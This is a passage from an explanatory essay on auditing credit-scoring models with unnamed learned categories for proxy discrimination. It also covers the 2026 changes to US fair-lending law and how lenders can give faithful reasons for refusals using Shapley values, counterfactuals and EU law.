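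It also helps to run the same probe on the raw inputs. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares raw inputs, ordinary embeddings and embeddings from an encoder trained to conceal a sensitive attribute. For each, it tests how well one probe predicts the attribute and another predicts the outcome. If the lender's probe does just as well on the original applications as on z1 and z2, the encoder has kept the information about the trait without concentrating it. If a fairness method makes both the attribute and the outcome harder to predict, it has probably damaged the embedding in general.

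### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A successful probe shows that the categories contain information about a trait, but the formula may not use it. Suppose that z1 has a correlation of 0.4 with the trait and that z2 has a correlation of either 0.4 or −0.4. As before, the two categories are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A probe would do equally well in both cases. The lender's formula adds 0.8·z1 and subtracts 0.6·z2, so its results are very different:

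| | z2 correlates 0.4 with the trait | z2 correlates −0.4 with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Trait variance that the categories explain | 32% | 32% |
| Correlation of the score with the trait | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Predicted risk for the average member of each group | 11% and 13% | 7% and 19% |
| Variation in log-odds lost by erasing the trait | 2% | 98% |

When both correlations are positive, the two terms nearly cancel and the score is almost unrelated to the trait. When z2's correlation is negative, the terms reinforce each other. The last row comes from concept erasure, which removes the combination of categories that best separates the groups. The lender could erase that combination with little effect on the score in the first case, but in the second it makes up nearly the whole formula, so the lender can't remove the trait this way without losing its credit model.

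Adler and colleagues test whether a model uses a trait by adjusting every other input until it no longer reveals the trait. They change each input as little as possible rather than deleting information. With two groups, they move each person's value to the midpoint between the two groups' values at that person's rank within their own group. The auditor then runs the original model on the adjusted data, without retraining it, and measures how much accuracy it loses. Adler and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same.

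The auditor can make the same adjustment to unnamed categories. Suppose the applicant in the table's second case, with z1 = 1.5 and z2 = −0.5, belongs to the group with the higher predicted risk. This group averages 0.4 on z1 and −0.4 on z2, and the other group has the opposite averages. If the values are equally spread within both groups, the adjustment changes the applicant's values to 1.1 and −0.1, and the predicted risk falls from 38% to 26%. The adjustment is a way to test the model rather than fix it, because to lend on the adjusted scores, the lender would have to know everyone's group and treat applicants differently because of it.

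On artificial data, the method found an influence that a direct test missed. A decision tree used only column A, and column B was always twice column A. Scrambling B changed none of the tree's predictions, so B appeared irrelevant. Removing everything that revealed B reduced consistency to 53%, close to guessing, because this also removed the information in A.

Adler and colleagues used census data to audit a decision tree that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Scrambling race or sex changed almost no predictions. Removing their indirect influence as well changed about 8% of predictions for race and 13% for sex. An auditor who relied on the scrambling test would have concluded that neither trait influenced the tree's predictions.

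These percentages probably include some disturbance from the adjustment itself. Consistency fell even further, to 83%, for a census weighting variable that should have little to do with a person's income. The lender could measure the disturbance by assigning applicants to two groups at random and repeating the audit with group membership as the trait. The real trait's result would count as evidence of influence only if it showed a larger change than the random trait's.

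Because the method adjusts one input or category at a time, Adler and colleagues don't guarantee that it removes all information about group membership. If z1 and z2 rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other, each can still have the same distribution in both groups. The method would then leave them unchanged, though a flexible model could still tell the groups apart. The method also can't show whether an influence is justified. Income may predict repayment and also differ between men and women, and whether to use it is not a statistical question.

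### Looking for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

The lender can also check whether another model would predict equally well with a smaller gap between groups. It might train 200 versions with different random seeds, settings and inputs, and record each one's AUC and the approval rates for each group. Suppose the current model has an AUC of 0.80 and approves 70% of men and 56% of women, while another version has the same AUC and approves 69% of men and 63% of women. The lender could then have avoided at least 8 percentage points of the 14-point gap without lowering AUC.

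The best of 200 versions may look better partly by luck, so the lender should check it on applicants whose data wasn't used in the search. If the search finds no better model, one may still exist among those nobody tried. None of this requires named categories, but names can suggest what to change. Staff who see "postcode" in a model might replace it with local house prices or drop it, whereas for z1 they can only retrain and compare.

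Methods that promise less biased categories need the same comparison. In the wavy-hair test, *FairSplit* reduced the gap between groups from 35.4 to 26.6 percentage points, but it also made the model less accurate. Average precision, which measures how well the model ranks the right images first, fell from 85.6% to 83.3%. On census data from Alabama, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports that embeddings trained to conceal gender offered a competitive balance of accuracy and fairness, whereas a tool called Correlation Remover made fairness much worse. Correlation Remover removes only linear relationships, but the boosted trees trained on its output can also use nonlinear ones.

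### When the lender does not know who belongs to which group

All of these tests require data on the protected trait, at least for a sample of people. U.S. mortgage records include race, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses the 2024 records. For most other loans, Regulation B, the federal rule on equal access to credit, generally bars lenders from asking about race or sex unless they are testing themselves for discrimination.

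Many lenders therefore estimate race, often from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates affect the measured gap between groups. Suppose the true approval rates are 70% and 50% in two groups of equal size, and the lender assigns one person in five to the wrong group at random. The measured rates will be 66% and 54%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

The errors can also exaggerate the gap if they aren't random. Suppose 60% of the second group live in segregated areas, and the lender approves 44% of them and 59% of the other 40%. If the method recognises only those in segregated areas as members of the second group, and classifies everyone in the first group correctly, the measured approval rates are about 67% and 44%, a gap of 23 points.

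A probe's results can be even more misleading when the traits are estimated. If the lender guessed race from addresses and z1 also depends on addresses, the probe may score well just by recovering the address. The lender would need to know some people's actual race to find out whether z1 contains information about it. It could invite a sample of borrowers to state their race for a self-test, though those who agree may not be typical.

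### What changed in US law in 2026

For almost fifty years, an American lender could break credit law by using a proxy for race or sex that it had not meant to create. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by traits that now include race, sex and age. From 1977, regulators also applied an "effects test", which lawyers call disparate impact. A practice that looked neutral but fell more heavily on a protected group could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less harmful means. Evidence came from comparing outcomes across groups and from looking for alternatives that would avoid the harm.

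The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the Act, removed this test from Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. In its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau argues mainly from the wording of the law. It says the Fair Housing Act refers to consequences when it forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and it found no such words in the credit law. Congressional reports from the 1970s did support looking at effects, but the CFPB gave them less weight than the text.

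The CFPB also worried that fear of liability would lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies, which might itself be unconstitutional. It thought the effects test could discourage new methods, including AI models that might extend credit to more people.

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Some critics said intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied that a neutral policy can still be illegal if it serves as a proxy or pretext for discrimination, and that any further gap in protection was Congress's choice.

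Housing groups and two analytics companies sued on 27 May, according to National Law Review's *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback* (2026). They argue that "on the basis of" refers to effects, because the Supreme Court used the phrase that way in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the Court also used "because of" in that opinion, with no apparent distinction between the two phrases. Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* describes the two companies as providers of statistical services and of software for finding bias in credit models, so they have a commercial interest as well as expertise.

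A second lawsuit followed on 29 October. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, says that credit discrimination persists, sometimes in "new and disguised ways" (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). As of 8 November, the amended rule was in force and the legal challenge was unresolved (Legal 500, *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments*, 2026).

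The credit law still forbids intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Court has also recognised such claims in employment, so employers that use unnamed categories to choose between job applicants can still face them. A presidential order of April 2025 made it federal policy to avoid using disparate-impact liability as far as possible, so these claims may now come mostly from private plaintiffs and states.

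Some states have their own effects tests. New Jersey recently adopted one, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Some lenders had asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep using estimated traits to check their lending. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance was too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws.

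### Intent and a category nobody chose

Under the new commentary to Regulation B, a neutral criterion that functions as a proxy is illegal only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". Probes and tests of influence can show whether z1 functions as a proxy, but not what anyone intended, and no one designed z1 the way a manager might decide to use postcodes.

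But people chose the inputs, the training data and the version to deploy. If a developer trained 200 versions and picked the one that refused the most Black applicants, the choice would be intentional even though nobody could say what z1 meant. The evidence would be in the records of how the developer chose among the versions, not in the formula.

A more likely case is harder to judge. Suppose an audit tells the lender that z1 and z2 together encode race and that an equally accurate model would halve the gap, but the lender keeps the old model because switching is expensive. The lender knows about the harm but may not want it, and the rule doesn't make clear whether knowledge is enough. In a passage on punitive damages, the CFPB calls reckless disregard for the law a form of intentional behaviour. A plaintiff might cite that, but the lender could reply that a harmful effect alone no longer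 breaks this law. The CFPB left the courts to decide what evidence of discrimination is sufficient.

*Fair Housing Groups Sue CFPB to Block New Anti-Discrimination Lending Rule* (Kearns, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the first lawsuit say lenders will now escape liability unless there is direct proof of intentional discrimination. The rule's wording doesn't require direct proof, but the plaintiffs' description is closer to how the CFPB now supervises lenders. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau told Congress in the spring that it was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An examiner might find an email explaining why someone chose a postcode, but there will be no such email about z1 if no one at the lender ever tested it.

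A lender with no other duty to test therefore has a reason not to, since an audit could create evidence that it knew. In 1996, Congress amended the credit law to encourage lenders to test themselves and correct what they found. A lender that does test can make its intentions easier to judge by recording which versions of the model it compared, how each treated the groups, and why it chose the one in use.

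## What can be told to a person the model has judged?

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 30%, so it refuses the applicant, whose predicted risk is 38%. Its staff know how the formula produced that figure, and they could truthfully write to the applicant, "Your z1 was 1.5." The applicant would learn nothing from this letter, and an American lender would probably break the law by sending it.

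### What an American lender has to say

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to explain refusals, and Regulation B sets out the details in CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within the next 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones, so it isn't enough to write that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

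The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, though the CFPB thinks a list of more than four is unlikely to help anyone. It must give the real reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with credit. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

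The commentary doesn't discuss learned categories. The formula does score z1, but "z1" means nothing to the person reading the letter. The lender could use a name instead, such as "recent borrowing to repay other debts", but if the name is wrong, the letter is wrong too, even if it sounds sensible. It is safer to leave the categories out and report the application entries that produced them. The encoder is part of the scoring system, so it seems fair to count its inputs among the factors the system scores.

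If a score neither approves nor refuses an application, and a loan officer then reviews and refuses it, the reasons for the refusal have to come from both stages. The lender's rule "review if z1 is above 1" works roughly this way, so a letter based only on the officer's notes might omit a reason that the lender has to disclose.

### The withdrawn circulars

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for adverse decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) says that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist in the bureau's sample letters when none of the listed reasons is accurate. According to HousingWire's *CFPB details legal requirements for lenders’ use of A.I*, the bureau wanted lenders to disclose specific reasons even if people were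 surprised or angry to learn what data had counted against them.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It gives three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). The bureau now wants to issue guidance only where guidance is necessary and makes compliance easier. It has less need for guidance because it is cutting back enforcement. And it doesn't think anyone was entitled to rely on documents that were never binding. The bureau says many of the documents went beyond the law, but doesn't cite either circular as an example. It also says the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

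The withdrawal did not change what lenders have to do. CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties, so withdrawing one removes no requirement. The Act still requires lenders to give specific reasons, and neither it nor Regulation B makes an exception for complicated models. The bureau's 2026 amendments removed the effects test but did not change the notice rules. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists three core changes, none of which concerns these notices.

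The CFPB is now less likely to act, because it said it would give low priority to enforcement against firms that don't follow the withdrawn guidance. Other federal regulators, state authorities and refused applicants can still enforce the law. The National Consumer Law Center has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC, 2025), although a judge doesn't have to accept the bureau's old reasoning.

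The sample letters may now cause more trouble than the complexity of the models. The CFPB still tells lenders that proper use of its forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. A lender that can't explain z1 might tick the closest box, such as "excessive obligations in relation to income". But the commentary's accuracy requirement is still in force, and ticking a box that doesn't match the decision probably isn't proper use.

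### Tracing a reason back to the inputs

Suppose that the lender's encoder is a pair of weighted sums:

z1 = 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2

z2 = 0.5·x3 − 0.5·x2

Here x1 is card use (the share of their card limits that a person has borrowed), x2 is the number of recent credit applications, and x3 is income stability. The lender has standardised all three, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The refused applicant has x1 = 1.5, x2 = 1.5 and x3 = 0.5, which gives z1 = 1.5 and z2 = −0.5, as before.

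To trace the reasons, the lender substitutes these sums into its formula:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.48·x1 + 0.62·x2 − 0.30·x3

The categories have disappeared, and every remaining term has a name. Each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the applicant's value:

| Input | Through z1 | Through z2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Recent applications | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
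| Income stability | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| All inputs | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

Recent applications therefore come first and card use second. Income stability helped the applicant, so it isn't a reason for the refusal. If the lender had looked only for the largest input to the largest category, it would have got the order wrong, because card use is the largest part of z1 but recent applications raise the risk through both categories.

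The totals in the last column also stay the same when the categories are rotated. Suppose that, after retraining, the encoder's first category equals 0.8·z1 − 0.6·z2 and its second equals 0.6·z1 + 0.8·z2. The formula becomes −2 plus the first category, with no weight on the second. The two categories now contribute 1.5 and 0 instead of 1.2 and 0.3, although the applicant and the score are the same. But substituting the inputs gives the same three weights, so the lender would send the same letter.

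Even with exact weights, the lender has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The figures above compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, but the commentary also allows a comparison with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people average 0.4 on card use, 1.3 on recent applications and −0.4 on income stability, which corresponds to a predicted risk of about 29%. Compared with them, the applicant's card use adds 0.53 to the log-odds and recent applications add only 0.12. Card use now comes first, because most people who barely pass have also made many applications.

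A letter that lists both inputs would be the same under either method. But with thirty inputs and room for four reasons, the choice of method can affect which inputs the applicant is told about. The lender should choose a method in advance so that nobody can pick the one that gives the less embarrassing answer.

### When the encoder is not a weighted sum

If the encoder is a neural network, no single set of weights applies to everyone. Suppose z1 is the lower of card use and recent applications, so it is high only when both are high. The applicant has 1.5 on both, so z1 is still 1.5 and still adds 1.2 to the log-odds. If either input had been average, z1 would have been 0 and added nothing. Crediting each input with the change it makes on its own therefore gives a total of 2.4, twice what z1 adds.

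Shapley values avoid this double counting. They come from game theory, where they were used to divide a reward fairly among players who earned it together. Here, one starts with an average applicant, changes the inputs to the refused applicant's values one at a time, and notes how much each change adds. If card use is changed first, it adds nothing, and recent applications then add 1.2. In the opposite order, card use adds the 1.2. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all orders, so each input gets 0.6.

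For input i out of n, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other people's records. For the weighted-sum encoder, this calculation gives the same 0.72, 0.93 and −0.15 as before.

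Thirty inputs can form more than a billion sets, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample. *Latent SHAP* (Bitton, Malach and colleagues, 2022) describes how the most popular tool, SHAP, does this. SHAP takes some background records, replaces chosen entries with the applicant's, and averages the model's predictions for the resulting mixtures. It then fits a linear model to those averages and uses the coefficients as its estimates. A related tool, LIME, generates variations on one case and fits a simple model to the predictions, giving more weight to the closest variations.

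Shapley values always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which makes them look more definite than they are. In the example, neither card use nor recent applications affected the score on its own, and the equal split between them is a convention about fairness rather than a finding about the model. A more informative letter would say that the lender refused because of heavy card use combined with several recent applications.

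Overlapping inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the lender records applications over the last three months and over the last six, and the two figures are nearly always similar. The 0.93 might then split into two contributions of about 0.47, both ranking below card use at 0.72. Retraining might give one of the two nearly all the weight and return it to first place, while barely changing the predictions. The lender can prevent this by adding up the contributions of inputs that measure the same thing before ranking them.

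Overlap also makes SHAP's mixtures unrealistic. If the refused applicant is 22 and a background record comes from someone with 15 years in the same job, one mixture will be a 22-year-old who has been in the same job since age seven. A neural encoder has never been trained on anyone like that, so its output may be almost arbitrary, but that output still affects the reasons in the applicant's letter.

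### Thousands of payments

Some encoders take inputs that are too small to serve as reasons. In *E.T.-RNN*, Babaev, Savchenko and colleagues (2019) describe a credit-scoring model tested on customers of a large European bank. Their network turns each transaction into an embedding, processes the embeddings in order, and estimates the customer's credit risk. They report that it clearly outperformed the methods they compared it with, and that a pilot with real loan applicants brought the bank significant financial gains.

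Suppose the lender adopts such a model and refuses someone with 3,000 card payments on record. If those payments together raise the log-odds by 1.5, the average contribution is 0.0005, so the lender can't cite a single $14 payment as the principal reason. It could add up the contributions by type of spending and find that cash withdrawals account for most of the total. But the network may have responded to the timing of the withdrawals, such as their falling on the day after payday. An applicant who withdraws no more cash than anyone else would then have good reason to be puzzled by a letter citing cash withdrawals.

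The lender could define a better summary, such as the share of each month's pay withdrawn within two days. This is easy to calculate from the payments, but many different payment histories give the same share, so the calculation can't be reversed. If the lender wants to know how the model would respond to a share of 20% instead of 80%, it has no particular list of payments to feed in. SHAP and LIME both need to convert a summary back into payments before they can give reasons in terms of that summary.

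Latent SHAP is an attempt to explain predictions in terms of named features using only a one-way translation from the model's inputs to those features. It creates many mixed cases, as SHAP does, and records the model's prediction and the named features for each. To estimate the prediction for a new combination of named features, it averages the recorded predictions, giving the most weight to the most similar cases. It then calculates Shapley values from these estimates.

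Bitton and colleagues first tested their method on invented data with eight inputs and a simple logistic regression. They used principal components as the named features because that translation is reversible, which let them calculate the correct explanations. With 200 background cases, the method's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the correct ones. Adding a little noise to the translation lowered the similarity to between 0.90 and 0.78. A simpler approach, which explained the original inputs and then translated the explanation, did very badly.

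A similarity of 0.93 does not guarantee that the lender can put the reasons in the right order. The correct contributions for the refused applicant are 0.72, 0.93 and −0.15. An explanation that swapped card use and recent applications would still have a similarity of 0.97 to the correct one. The similarity would also be 0.97 if those two were right but income stability were given as +0.15, which would wrongly count something that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal.

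The realistic test used photographs of celebrities, not credit data. One network judged whether a face was attractive, and another supplied named features such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings". The correct explanations weren't known, so the researchers judged the results by eye and checked that, overall, they resembled the correlations between the features and attractiveness in the data. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that ignored the network and reported those correlations would also have passed. The explanations also depended on the settings. For one photograph, "high cheekbones" ranked seventh in importance with 50 background cases but dropped out of the top nine with 150.

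The lender can at least test whether its stated reasons affect the model's prediction. If the letter gives cash withdrawals as the reason, staff can replace the applicant's withdrawals with those of several customers the model approved, keep the other payments, and score the edited histories. If the predicted risk hardly changes, the letter is wrong. If the risk falls below 30%, the reason has some support, though staff would also need to check that the edited histories are realistic.

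### A reason can be faithful and still mislead

In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) reject the use of tools like SHAP and LIME to explain important decisions afterwards, arguing that such explanations are often unfaithful, incomplete or misleading. They want lenders to use models whose own logic supplies the reason for a decision, and they read American credit law as requiring completely faithful explanations.

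That isn't enough for a model like the lender's, whose terms have no names. Their objection is also much weaker against the substitution used for the weighted-sum encoder, because that substitution is exact algebra and involves no second model. It applies fully to Latent SHAP, where the named features and the predictions for new combinations are both estimates.

Zhong and colleagues avoid the naming problem by working with if-then rules about named inputs. They worry that faithful reasons also help competitors copy a model. Suppose one of a lender's rules is to refuse everyone with an income below $5,000. Using their method, the lender might tell a 20-year-old that it refused them because their income was below $5,000 and they were 20 or younger. Everyone who fits that description would be refused, so the explanation is faithful by the researchers' definition, but it conceals that the rule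 covers older people too. The researchers would add a warning that there may be other reasons.

Their defence is that the lender could split its rule in two at age 20 without changing any decision, and the explanation would then match a real rule. This is logically sound, but a 20-year-old might reasonably conclude that waiting until their next birthday would help, when it would not. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the commentary, which allows only reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored.

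### What would have had to be different

A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what change would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in 2017 partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works. The usual method searches for an altered application x′ that minimises this sum:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the altered application, y′ is the score the applicant needed, and d measures how far x′ is from the real application x. A large λ forces the search to reach the required score, and the distance term keeps the changes small.

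For the refused applicant, the log-odds have to fall from −0.5 to about −0.85, a predicted risk of 30%. Suppose applicants have made an average of two applications in the last six months, with a standard deviation of two, and use an average of 30% of their card limits, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The refused applicant has therefore made five applications and uses 60% of their limits. With four applications, the predicted risk would have been 31%, still too high, and with three it would have been 25%. With five applications but only 45% of the card limits used, it would have been just under 30%. The lender could send either explanation, or both.

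Counterfactuals have an advantage over Shapley values here because anyone with access to the model can check them by scoring the altered application, without having to agree on how to divide credit between inputs. They also work for nonlinear encoders and don't have to mention the model's categories.

A true counterfactual can still be bad advice. An applicant who learns that card use of 45% would have been low enough might open another card to raise their total limit. Card use falls to 45%, but the new card adds a sixth application, and the predicted risk is now 37%, barely lower than at the start. To give advice that works, the lender would have to look for changes a person can make and account for their side effects. It would also have to say how long the advice holds, because the next version of the model may have different weights.

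When a model's input is thousands of raw payments, the smallest change that would reverse its decision may be meaningless. A neural network might have approved a rejected applicant if six payments of under $5 had happened on a Tuesday instead of a Wednesday. Telling the applicant this would be accurate but useless. It should worry the lender, though, because it suggests that the model is responding to coincidences in the data.

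### What European law adds

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

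The Court held that the company responsible must explain, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It said that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. This is a problem for the lender because its most accurate account of the decision is a short formula whose terms the customer can't interpret. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

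The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The lender can't refuse to disclose its weights just because they are valuable, though it may not have to give them to the applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 can also apply when a loan officer makes the final choice.

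The GDPR right already applies. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right in Article 86. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 isn't one of those duties, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so lawyers may well disagree about whether credit applicants can use it before December 2027.

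### Can the applicant use the answer?

A traced reason is most useful when the data are wrong. Suppose three of the applicant's five recorded applications are really a credit provider's marketing checks. An applicant who learns that the lender counted five applications will know that something is wrong. If the lender gives only the words "recent credit applications", which is all the American rule requires, the applicant might assume that it counted the two they really made. The lender should therefore include the recorded figure.

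Reasons also help when an entry is accurate but gives the wrong impression. Suppose instead that the applicant did make all five applications, but for the same car loan, to compare offers. A loan officer who accepts this can count them as one and run the model again. The predicted risk falls from 38% to 15%, and the lender approves the loan. The applicant could not have made this argument about z1, and the officer could not have acted on it.

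The applicant can improve their score without changing their income or debts. If they wait six months without applying for credit, the old applications drop out of the count and the predicted risk falls. If many applicants learn to wait, the count may predict risk less accurately, and the lender will have to retrain the model.

The weight on an input is harder for an applicant to contest. An applicant can see that recent applications counted against them, but they can't tell from their own letter whether 0.62 is a reasonable weight, because checking it requires comparing the scores and outcomes of many borrowers. An American lender doesn't even have to disclose the weight. Similarly, no patient could have discovered the pneumonia model's asthma error from an explanation of their own score.

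## Is understanding the categories necessary to justify using the model?

The lender can give the refused applicant accurate reasons without finding out what z1 means. It can also test the model's accuracy, watch for drift and compare how the model treats men and women. A director might fairly ask why anyone needs to understand z1 before the lender relies on it.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification shows that a decision is good, but doesn't have to describe how the decision-maker reached it. If 38% of past borrowers with scores like the applicant's defaulted, the lender has some justification for refusing, even though that default rate doesn't explain z1.

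### Pursuing the goals directly

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued against treating interpretability as a requirement. As Buchholz (2022) reports in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, she holds that interpretability "serves as a means to an end, rather than being an end in itself". People want models that are safe or don't discriminate, and vague words like "interpretable" obscure those goals. An organisation that can reach its goals in other ways can do without interpretability.

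A lender can often correct its model's errors without understanding the learned categories. Suppose the model overstates the risk of self-employed applicants. One team could spend three months working out how z1 and z2 respond to self-employment. Another could add 2,000 self-employed borrowers to the training data, retrain the model and find that most of the error has gone. The lender wants correct probabilities, and the second team would supply them sooner.

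Buchholz says that before choosing a method, an organisation should state what it wants to explain, to whom and for what purpose. An applicant with no technical training who asks why they were refused needs to know how their details led to that decision, not how the system works inside. On this view, there is little point in asking what z1 means until someone says what they would do with the answer.

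The argument is weaker when nobody can list all the goals in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, agree that some systems, such as those that sort post or place adverts, don't need to be interpretable. They say the need arises from incompleteness, meaning that people have left something they care about out of the problem they gave the computer. They distinguish this from uncertainty, which can be measured. The applicant's 38% expresses uncertainty. But if z1 partly reflects whether a branch types its notes in capital letters, the lender can't test for that until someone thinks of it.

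People may also pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones that matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that judging interpretability by its practical uses can become "an excuse for vagueness" if researchers claim success on easy substitutes. A lender would make this mistake if it checked whether a model's AUC was above 0.78 instead of whether the model was sound.

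### The comparison with medicine

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. These cases support an argument for using opaque models in medicine. The argument is that theories of disease are often too incomplete to trust, and that careful trials can show that something works even when no theory explains how.

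Plausible medical explanations can turn out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. About half of the drugs that reach phase III, the last stage of testing before approval, fail there, although their developers usually had a plausible account of why they should work. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because doctors can follow its reasoning may therefore miss diagnoses for the sake of an incorrect explanation.

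The argument comes with three conditions. A hospital should use a model only for the task it was validated on, just as regulators approve a drug for specific uses. It should compare the model with ordinary care in a prospective trial, and it should keep checking the model afterwards. These conditions would have ruled out using the pneumonia model to decide admissions.

Most predictive models have much weaker evidence behind them than aspirin. In a drug trial, researchers choose at random who gets the drug, so they measure the effect of using it. A back-test checks only whether the model's predictions came true. The aspirin sold today is also the same compound that researchers tested, whereas the lender's next retraining may replace z1 with a different category that the earlier back-test did not cover.

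Doctors may also ignore a system they can't understand. Suppose an opaque system is right in 95% of cases, a readable one in 90%, and doctors working alone in 80%. Suppose also that doctors follow the opaque system half the time and the readable one nine times in ten, and are no more likely to follow good advice than bad. They will then be right in 87.5% of cases with the opaque system and 89% with the readable one. But if the hospital could persuade them to follow the opaque system nine times in ten, they would be right in 93.5%. Lipton warns that building doctors' trust through transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of better care, and that a demand for transparency may just reflect an institution's prejudice against new methods.

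### The case for models that people can check

Rudin doubts that opaque models are usually more accurate, and she also objects to them on ethical grounds. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that decisions with serious consequences should come from models whose workings people can check directly. One of her reasons is that staff can make mistakes when entering data. COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, the chance of at least one mistake on a given form is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. The company that designed the score would lose nothing if such a mistake kept a prisoner in jail for years.

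Rudin also points out that people often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to allow for that separately, and many judges may not realise this. The lender's staff face a similar problem with z1. Suppose a loan officer learns that an applicant's employer is in trouble and adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which raises the predicted risk from 38% to 50%. If z1 already adds 0.4 for the same problem, the officer should have added only 0.1, for a risk of 40%, but the officer can't tell whether it does without knowing what z1 measures.

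Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker rule would make companies that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. It isn't obvious how either rule would apply to the lender's formula, since she says interpretability means different things in different fields. But she usually expects an interpretable model to be useful to someone or to fit what people know about the subject. For example, a developer can require that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise, but nobody could write a similar requirement for z1.

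Others object that a reliable procedure isn't enough, because an institution owes reasons to anyone its decisions harm. A prisoner denied parole would want to know why the board thinks they are dangerous, not just that its psychiatrist is right 95% of the time. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that most research on explaining AI aims to help people judge whether a decision is justified, and notes that they may want to challenge or appeal it.

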